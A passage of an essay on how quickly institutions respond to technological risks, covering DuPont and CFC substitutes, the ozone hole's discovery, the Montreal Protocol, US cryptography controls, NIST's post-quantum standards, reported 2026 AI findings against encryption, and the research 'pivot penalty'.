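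Regulation could have created the missing market for substitutes. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond sprays and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organize an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office the following year, had little interest in new regulation. DuPont had helped defeat the measure most likely to make its own substitutes profitable. This was rational as long as it earned money from CFCs and could not be sure of leading the market for substitutes.

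DuPont may also have dropped the program because scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. Its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) lists these reports among the reasons for DuPont's decision. But if the program ended in 1981, DuPont dropped it while the official estimate was still high, and the later reports can only have confirmed the choice.

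### Who found the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply each southern spring. They had used a long series of readings from a ground instrument. Shanklin had joined in 1977 and spent much of his time checking a backlog of handwritten figures, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. He recalls in *Reflections on the ozone hole* that the station's measurements were not originally meant to track long-term changes in ozone.

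NASA had a much larger program, and its Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. Two NASA scientists, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), reject the popular story that NASA's software discarded the low Antarctic readings and that nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. They give a more ordinary explanation in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

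Slow computers had put the processing about nine months behind, so the readings for October 1983 were not ready until mid-1984. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of how much ozone lies overhead. It flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable. The team noticed the jump in flagged readings within hours, ruled out a faulty satellite and looked for ground measurements to compare. The American station at the South Pole had reported values about twice as high. Those values were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, but they made the satellite readings look wrong instead. The Halley readings would have shown that the South Pole values were wrong, but the British had not sent them to the international archive.

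In October 1984, new South Pole data agreed with the satellite data. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December and showed its first map of the hole in August 1985, three months after the British paper. This account comes from NASA scientists defending their own program, but RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, also reports that the team had noticed and investigated the low values.

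The two programs nearly helped each other. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA office in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. That office did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone passed the question to the team that did. That team could not have answered immediately anyway, because the data had not yet been processed. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station, but few people paid attention.

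This is some evidence for the pluralists, since several independent programs were watching and one noticed what a bigger one could not confirm. Governments ran all of them, so the advantage came from the number of observers, not from market competition. Yet Andersen and colleagues say that stations had recorded ozone losses of about 20 percent as early as 1981, and that their staff neither published the figures nor consulted the other stations at the time.

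### Why DuPont changed its position

The discovery alarmed the public, especially after the *New York Times* printed NASA's map in November 1985. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modeled what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. That September the company publicly supported an international limit on emissions, and it also decided that year to revive its research on substitutes.

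Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit and the threat of regulation explain much of this change. The ban on sprays had left American producers with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would pay such prices only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Steed also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. Unlike those rules, a treaty would also bind European competitors.

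DuPont said that it acted mainly on the science. In September 1986 it said that researchers could not specify a safe rate of growth, so it was prudent to limit emissions while research continued. On March 15, 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over much of the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within about ten days the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had always followed the best available science.

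The two accounts are less opposed than they seem. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so its managers risked little by listening to their scientists. But the panel's report did not require any particular policy, as Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and most companies that used CFCs still wanted to keep to the treaty's existing limits. One DuPont vice-president urged colleagues to announce first because he thought a competitor otherwise would. The best evidence is the 1986 statement, in which DuPont wrote that alternatives existed, that neither "the market-place nor regulatory policy" had provided the incentive to develop them, and that with such incentives it could introduce them in volume in roughly five years. By its own account, then, a scientific warning and a list of promising compounds had not been enough to make the company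 develop substitutes.

### The treaty, and research before and after it

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required high-income countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the ban could later be extended to products made with them, so companies could not avoid the limits by moving production to those countries. Amendments in London in 1990 turned the cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and amendments in Copenhagen in 1992 extended the treaty to more chemicals.

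Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the treaty forced industry to find substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others have argued that American firms already had substitutes and supported the treaty for that reason. Dugoua tested these claims by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes. Twelve of the substitutes came from an industry-sponsored report of 1988 and two from histories of the negotiations. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, few of them from before 1987.

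Patents may have risen across the chemical industry for other reasons, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with substances that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. These have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone. She dropped any that appeared far more often than the substitutes, then chose the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. She also adjusted for differences in subject matter, using software that sorts documents by vocabulary.

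Dugoua's first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the change in the control group, an increase of almost 400 percent. Articles rose by about 13 a year from a base of roughly two, which she summarizes as a 500 percent increase.

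Her second method treats all 14 substitutes as one. It builds a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of control substances that closely follows the substitutes before the treaty, and measures how far the real substitutes diverge from it afterward. This gives an increase of about 135 percent for patents, or 84 a year, and about 180 percent for articles, or 49 a year. These figures are lower than the first method's and probably safer, because nearly 40 percent of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the first method counts such a patent once for each.

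| | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Increase, difference-in-differences | About 400% | About 500% |
| Increase, synthetic control | About 135% | About 180% |
| First clear effect, difference-in-differences | 1989 | 1990 |
| First clear effect, synthetic control | 1989 | 1992 |

Under the first method, the effect on patents became statistically clear two years after the treaty, and the effect on articles after three. Such delays are normal because researchers need time to produce something worth patenting and journals take months to review articles. However, the redirection lag was about 15 years when measured from 1974.

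Dugoua also tested whether firms had finished their substitutes before the treaty and hidden them. Firms with secret processes would have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, before a competitor could, so patents should have jumped within months. Instead, the monthly count rose gradually. Secrets would also have been hard to keep, because producers had to try out substitutes with customers. Of the 566 firms that filed patents on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents.

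The big producers had a head start. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Falkner, relying on trade press reports, estimates that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. That work may have shortened the later search, but most of the two companies' patents date from 1989 or later.

Consumer anger over the ozone hole, which scientists established in 1987 and 1988 was caused by CFCs, is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in patents. Dugoua identified six substitutes whose uses consumers never see, such as cooling large buildings or cleaning precision parts, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. This doesn't rule out pressure on company managers from news coverage, investors or their own scientists.

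Timing is a harder problem for the design, because its estimates combine the effects of the treaty's signing with those of the ratifications, the stricter amendments and the American law of 1990 that put them into effect. High-income countries all ratified between April and December 1988, so comparing early and late ratifiers would not separate these effects. The panel's report and DuPont's announcement also came after the signing but before the first measurable effect, and either could have persuaded other firms that CFCs were finished. DuPont had restarted its program a year before the treaty, which suggests that expected regulation mattered as well as the final text. Dugoua's figures are good evidence that research surged once binding limits were in place, but weaker evidence of how much of the surge the 1987 treaty would have produced alone.

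The count of 14 molecules also leaves out much of the change. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals moved to fluorinated replacements. In the rest, companies adopted different methods, contained the chemicals or did without them. The study omits any patents on water-based cleaning that mention none of the 14 molecules, so the true redirection was probably larger than it measured.

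### Competing substitutes and shared tests

The treaty limited CFCs without saying what should replace them. According to Falkner, the negotiators never seriously considered having governments run the search for substitutes. The producers DuPont, Atochem of France and Montedison of Italy expanded HCFCs, which were ready sooner, while developing HFCs. ICI, the main British producer, moved more directly to HFCs. In 1988, observers did not expect commercial production of the leading refrigerant, HFC-134a, before 1993. DuPont raised its spending on substitutes from over $30 million that year to over $45 million in 1989, and announced that it would begin producing HFC-134a by the end of 1990.

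Safety testing could have slowed all the producers. DuPont and Allied expected the tests on their new refrigerants to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently given up on a promising solvent after it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If the producers had tested the same compounds separately, they would have repeated one another's work.

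Producers from around the world therefore set up two joint programs in late 1987 and early 1988. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) studied whether the new compounds were toxic to people. The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) studied what happened to them in the atmosphere. Thirteen companies took part at first, and seventeen by the mid-1990s. The companies could choose respected scientists to do the work, and the results carried more weight with regulators in many countries. They still competed over how to manufacture and sell the compounds.

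In the invented example of the ten solvent makers, each firm waited for another to pay for the $10 million study. The CFC producers paid for their toxicity studies without an authority to commission them, but only after governments had set a deadline. Each producer then needed approved substitutes, and none gained from finding out after its competitors that a chemical was toxic.

Customers sometimes moved faster than the producers. Electronics manufacturers had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, and American military specifications required it. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a substitute cleaning method, and others found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning. The US armed forces, whose specifications had held up the change, later helped it along by dropping them. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

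Refrigerator makers had close ties to the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Larger German companies resisted the design at first but then adopted it, and by 1996 it had 90 percent of the country's household refrigerator market. American safety rules kept it out of the United States, where manufacturers chose HFC-134a.

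HFCs do little harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down as well. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but producers and officials largely ignored them. Having many firms search for replacements produced a wider range of solutions than one laboratory probably would have found, but it also let producers favor the replacements closest to what they already sold.

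### Europe and the Soviet Union

The European Community resisted restrictions on CFCs longer than the United States did. In the late 1970s West Germany called without success for a Community-wide ban on CFC sprays, while Canada, Sweden and a few other countries acted alone. Britain and France, which both had large producers, remained the most reluctant members. Europe's spray makers kept using CFCs through most of the 1980s. In 1987 cosmetic and convenience sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by ozone damage.

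The Community signed the treaty in Montreal and took more than a year to turn it into its own law, but then moved quickly. The European spray industry switched to hydrocarbons within about two years of the treaty, roughly a decade after its American counterpart. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out. It set a target of 1995 the following April and stopped production in 1994. In 1989 the Community decided to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush announced the same goal for the United States the next day. The Community finished about a year ahead of the treaty's schedule.

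Europe's first restrictions were delayed because many governments had to agree, much as extra vetoes cause delay in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. American states and cities could act on sprays without waiting for Washington. But after Germany changed its position, the European arrangement helped speed up action, as German pressure in 1989 moved the more reluctant governments toward an earlier date.

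The Soviet Union made CFCs in state factories, so no competing firm could win customers with a safer product. It joined the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed governments to cooperate on ozone research, and signed the Montreal Protocol in December 1987. These dates do not show when its leaders accepted the risk, since governments also sign treaties for diplomatic reasons. Soviet leaders did not treat the risk as urgent enough to change their plans. The Protocol's negotiators added an exception, mainly for the Soviet Union, that let a country finish factories already under construction. The country's national plan had to have included the factories before 1987, and they had to be complete by the end of 1990, the last year of the Soviet five-year plan.

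Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for high-income countries. It stopped making CFCs only at the end of 2000, after foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. Western European producers had stopped about five years earlier. The Soviet plan is only part of the explanation, because Russia's economy had since collapsed and its factories had little money to convert to anything else.

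## Cryptography: when the central authority wants a different kind of safety

Producers and regulators argued for years about how much harm CFCs did, but neither side saw any benefit in a thinner ozone layer. In cryptography, the strong codes that one side wanted for protection were a threat to the other. An enemy can use a strong code to hide messages that a government may need to read to prevent an attack, but a weak code leaves bank transfers, medical records and telephone calls open to anyone who can break it. By the late 1970s people had described both risks in public. The NSA, which had to read foreign messages as well as protect American ones, worried more about strong codes spreading abroad, while most researchers outside the government worried more about weak codes at home.

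This disagreement changes what counts as a fast response. The NSA considered publishing better codes hazardous, so it saw quick restraint as a success, but the researchers considered the same work safety research, which any restraint delayed.

### Pressure on academic researchers

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier, which was more practical for armies than for shoppers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to agree on a key even if others are listening. Suppose the two people openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. One secretly picks 6, divides 5<sup>6</sup> by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes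 the key. An eavesdropper who saw all four public numbers would have to work out one of the secret powers, which is impractical if the number used in place of 23 has hundreds of digits. In 1977 three scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a related system, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had already shown in 1970 that such a system was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997, so nobody outside could use or build on them.

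The NSA also had secret knowledge that affected public safety. In 1977 the US standards agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted a cipher with 56-bit keys that IBM had designed with the NSA's advice. Diffie and Hellman argued that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, and other critics suspected a hidden flaw. Around 1990 two Israeli scientists published a powerful new attack on such ciphers and found that IBM's design resisted it unusually well. One of its designers later explained that IBM had known of the attack in 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The secret advice had therefore protected users against this attack, but the short key left them exposed to a machine that could try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

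Pressure on the researchers themselves began in July 1977, when an NSA employee warned the professional society of electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at its coming conference could break arms export law. The agency denied prompting him. That October, Hellman presented his two students' papers himself on a Stanford lawyer's advice, because a long court case could have ruined the students' careers. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent, but withdrew it within months, after protests.

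The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to persuasion. A study group of academics, lawyers and officials recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the scheme had no legal force and gradually fell out of use.

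Biologists who followed the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research had a list of experiments to postpone and could debate the reasons, whereas cryptographers had to trust the NSA, which could not explain its objections without revealing secrets. Cryptographers could also get funding elsewhere, since the National Science Foundation had kept its own program when the NSA offered to take it over. One person could also defeat the arrangement. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, but someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

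Open research grew throughout these years. Cryptographers began an annual conference in California in 1981 and founded an international association soon afterward. This record would not show whether any researchers quietly chose another subject.

### Short keys for export

The government had far more success restricting encryption products than restricting papers. American law treated encryption as a munition, so firms needed a license to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on the applications. From 1992 mass-market software could get quick approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and vastly longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare time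 on about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

At Congress's request, the National Research Council examined the policy, and its 1996 report set out the government's reasons. The government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad and to monitor and influence what firms developed. Officials knew they could not stop the spread forever, but they valued the delay because uncoded or weakly coded foreign messages were easier to read. The police had a similar interest in wiretaps at home, where encryption of any strength was legal.

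Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances and heard the classified case. They concluded that the secret details were not essential to the policy debate, although officials had often told critics that outsiders did not know enough to judge. The panel found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that export controls weakened protection inside the United States because firms preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere. It wanted the government to relax the controls rather than abolish them, and suggested making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

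Diffie and the computer scientist Susan Landau made a broader case against the policy in *Privacy on the Line* (1998). They argued that people could once have a private conversation by walking out of earshot, and that encryption gives the same protection to people who talk by telephone or computer. They described how American officials had abused wiretaps, including by eavesdropping on Martin Luther King Jr., and argued that the government had produced little evidence that encryption was obstructing the police. Diffie had helped invent the technology, but the panel, which included former senior officials, agreed with much of the practical argument.

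The Clinton administration tried to satisfy both sides. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while two government agencies each held half of the information needed to decrypt them. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, but the government let five outside experts examine it, and they found no weakness.

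The weakness was in the block of data that each chip sent to identify the key to be unlocked. The receiving chip checked that block with a code of only 16 bits. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. The call would then be encrypted, but the police could not unlock it. Few of the devices sold outside government. Buyers had stronger reasons than this flaw to avoid them, especially foreign buyers, who did not want the American government to hold their keys.

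In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued over rules that required a license to publish a cipher he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court panel agreed in May 1999. The full court decided to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's ruling, but by then the government was loosening its export controls. In January 2000 new rules let firms export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a government review.

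Restrictions on products therefore continued for more than 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, while the serious pressure on publication lasted about four. A government can control sales more easily than ideas, because a large company has offices, customers and a legal department, and cannot sell its software anonymously.

### What the weak versions left behind

The delay continued after the rules changed. Browsers and websites agree on a cipher at the start of each connection by comparing lists of the ciphers they support. Programmers added export-grade ciphers to those lists in the 1990s, and many never removed them.

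In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could make some common browsers and websites fall back on a 512-bit RSA key, a length chosen to satisfy the old export rules. Breaking a key that short took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the websites that browsers trusted for secure connections were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site.

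Logjam, announced that May, was a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman method. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), found that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular still accepted the export version. Most of these shared the same 512-bit prime, so after a week of calculation on that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. They also estimated that a government had the resources to do the same for a common 1024-bit prime, and could then eavesdrop on 18 percent of the most popular secure sites.

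These figures count sites that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many attacks took place. They do show how long a weak standard can survive, since both flaws were discovered fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules that had produced them. This is an unusually pure case of Collingridge's entrenchment, because no factory or group of workers depended on the old ciphers, which remained only because people had forgotten to remove them.

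### Thirty years to replace the codes

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses the behavior of very small particles to calculate, could quickly factor numbers and find the secret powers in the Diffie–Hellman method. It would break encryption based on factoring, Diffie–Hellman, and elliptic-curve cryptography, a version of the same idea that uses points on a curve and needs shorter keys. No such machine existed, but an adversary could record encrypted messages and decrypt them once one was built. That is a serious risk for an agency whose secrets must last 75 years, though it matters little for a shopping order.

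The NSA was slow to act on this in public. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts the history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the agency urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would also break. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms. None had been standardized, so NIST organized a public competition to find them.

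NIST had its own reasons to be open. In 2006 it had approved an NSA-favored method of generating random numbers. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a hidden key for predicting its output. Documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

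NIST issued the formal call in December 2016 and received 82 submissions from teams in 25 countries. It published the complete ones, invited everyone to break them, and narrowed the field over several rounds. In 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering as a backup, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's underlying idea had been public since 2011. Rival teams had good reason to look for such flaws, and fewer people would have been looking in a secret review.

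| Date | Step | Years since Shor's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor shows how a quantum computer could break public-key codes | 0 |
| 2006 | Researchers hold the first conference on codes that resist quantum computers | 12 |
| August 2015 | NSA tells users to prepare for new codes | 21 |
| December 2016 | NIST calls for submissions | 22 |
| July 2022 | NIST chooses its first four methods | 28 |
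| August 2024 | NIST publishes three finished standards | 30 |

The competition took seven years and eight months, about a quarter of the total. Most of the delay came earlier, when the only people working on the problem were researchers who had chosen it themselves. The delay was not obviously a mistake, since a standard adopted in 2000 would have relied on much less mature mathematics. But the machines that use these codes also have to change, and most of that work could start only after 2024.

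NIST's process relied on many independent researchers, with NIST setting the timetable. Like the WHO network that looked for the cause of SARS, it needed an organizer, but NIST also made the final choice. Its weakness is that three of the four methods chosen in 2022 depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nelson's parallel prototypes would have the same weakness if they all relied on one assumption. In 2025, NIST added a backup that doesn't depend on lattices.

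### Weaknesses found by AI

Anthropic, an American AI company, tested that shared assumption in 2026. On November 16 it gave several outside cryptographers results on lattices that its AI had found, and published them two weeks later. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the main result is a new quantum attack on lattices with a regular structure, the kind that NIST's standards use. As keys get longer, the computation it requires grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks. At the lengths people use, however, it needs vastly more computation than those attacks, which are already impractical. The cryptographers expected the attack to improve. They advised continuing the move to the new standards, combining them with methods based on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives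 even if they are somewhat less efficient.

The ordinary open process worked quickly here, but a second set of findings was handled privately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

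On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes now in use. Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes. It did not name the weakness. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the methods the NSA wanted dropped with those it still allowed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bernstein designed one of these curves. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion, and noted that RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits was still acceptable. If they are right,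 an organization that ignored the NSA's advice in 2005 and lengthened its RSA keys is now better protected against this weakness than one that moved to 256-bit curves.

The following day, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk systems. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian objects that NIST did not name any affected algorithm and that its statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he adds that, as he understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret.

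In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

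The statement did not mention a pause. But the next day a Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei confirmed the request but said it was unclear whether every company complied.

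If the sources are right, restraint came one to two months before recognition, the reverse of the usual order. The recognition on December 2 was only partial. Operators learned which codes to abandon, which is more than the public in Guangdong learned about SARS in January 2003, but outside researchers learned too little to check the advice.

The NSA could arrange this pause by talking to a few companies, because only they had models that good. In 1977, by contrast, it faced professors who needed little more than paper and a university computer. When an industry is concentrated in a few companies, a central authority can therefore gain control quickly without any new law, at least inside its own borders.

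### Secrecy until the repairs are in place

The argument for secrecy is that attackers can use a published attack at once, while repairs take time. A software company can often fix its own bug within days, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every product that relies on it, and thousands of organizations have to replace the code separately. New standards already exist, so secrecy would no longer be needed once most systems had switched. Officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

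The weakness may not stay secret until the repairs are complete. Anthropic and OpenAI may need until the end of June 2027 to finish moving their own systems, almost seven months after their statement, although their critical systems should finish sooner. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory looked for the same weakness and found it 90 days later, it would know about it before the repairs were complete. A general gap between models is a poor guide to when someone will make a particular discovery, so the secret might last longer, or others might already know it. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

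Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of the case for secrecy. She welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks careful disclosure is essential when people need time to make repairs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, she argues, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a stake in the field's growth because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. When Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement, both had stopped the work she was defending, according to Reuters.

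Her point is especially strong during a migration. Governments are telling everyone to move quickly to lattice-based codes, and the AI models that found flaws in the older codes are among the best tools for testing the new ones. A pause on all cryptography research would stop those tests just as the world comes to depend on their results. A narrower rule could keep methods of attacking the older codes secret while letting work on the new standards continue. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results had welcomed that kind of research from AI companies, with responsible disclosure.

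Soghoian thinks that secrecy also makes the repairs worse, because frightened organizations will rush an upgrade that needs planning and testing. He asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The public has no evidence either way, but the question is fair, since an agency that reads other people's messages benefits from a flaw nobody else has noticed. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and NIST to speak for the government. The NSA's public advice, though, now puts strong codes first, and this time it asks everyone to adopt them sooner, but the agency still wants to control the search for weaknesses.

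The rules it has proposed to the companies would go well beyond the voluntary review of 1981. According to Reuters, they could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the NSA see significant findings first. It is unclear whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. The government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then no longer be allowed to see it. Something similar happened in January 1987, when the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered three Israeli scientists to keep secret a method of proving identity that they had already presented in public. The government withdrew that order within days.

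## How fast researchers change subject, and whether they stay

For twelve years after Shor showed that a quantum computer could break public-key codes, the researchers looking for replacements had no conference of their own. Cryptographers could have moved to that problem fairly easily, but few did. Whoever calls for a change of direction, it happens through thousands of such individual decisions. Histories usually give the dates of the call and the budget, but don't follow the researchers who changed subject or later went back to their old one. Economists and data scientists have begun to measure what researchers give up when they move.

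### What researchers lose by moving far

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far researchers move between subjects by comparing the journals cited in each paper with those cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. The score is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a toxicologist's recent papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the next paper cites B 15 times and a new journal, C, 20 times. If each set of counts is a vector, the score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

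1 − (40 × 15) / (50 × 25) = 0.52

The 50 and 25 are the lengths of the vectors. For patents, Hill and colleagues used the technology classes of the patents an inventor cites.

The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's regional news site. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. About 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest moves were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. Papers from large moves were also harder to publish, and the penalty has grown over the decades.

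Researchers who are doing badly may be the most likely to move, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers pushed to move by outside events. Starting from 13,455 retracted papers, they followed scientists who had been building on the withdrawn work. These scientists moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their papers fell. Some of that fall may come from losing a promising line of work, so the retractions are good evidence that moving lowers impact but weaker evidence of how much.

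The measure of distance matters less. When Hill and colleagues used 154 broad fields instead of 40,225 journals, the moves looked shorter but the penalty remained.

Inventors tend to make either very small or very large moves between subjects. Hill and colleagues suggest that companies often tell some inventors to enter a new area and others to continue in the old one. If so, a manager can move people much further than they would choose to go. But patents from large moves also had less impact, so an authority that can order people to change subject does not avoid this loss of impact.

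COVID-19 prompted the largest voluntary movement of researchers to a new subject. By August 2021, more than 700,000 people from all 174 scientific subfields had published papers on it. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* reports that their number grew far faster than the number publishing on H1N1 flu, Zika, Ebola, HIV or tuberculosis ever had, and warns that many of the newcomers may have lacked the right background.

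Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 COVID-19 papers from 2020 alone. They scored how little a paper's sources overlapped with those its author had used before. One example author scored 0.95 for a COVID-19 paper, meaning almost no overlap, while another scored 0.18. COVID-19 papers generally had more impact than other papers because so many people wanted information about the disease, but their impact dropped sharply the further authors had moved from their old field. A scientist with no relevant training could therefore gain citations by switching to COVID-19, even if the work was weaker than a specialist's.

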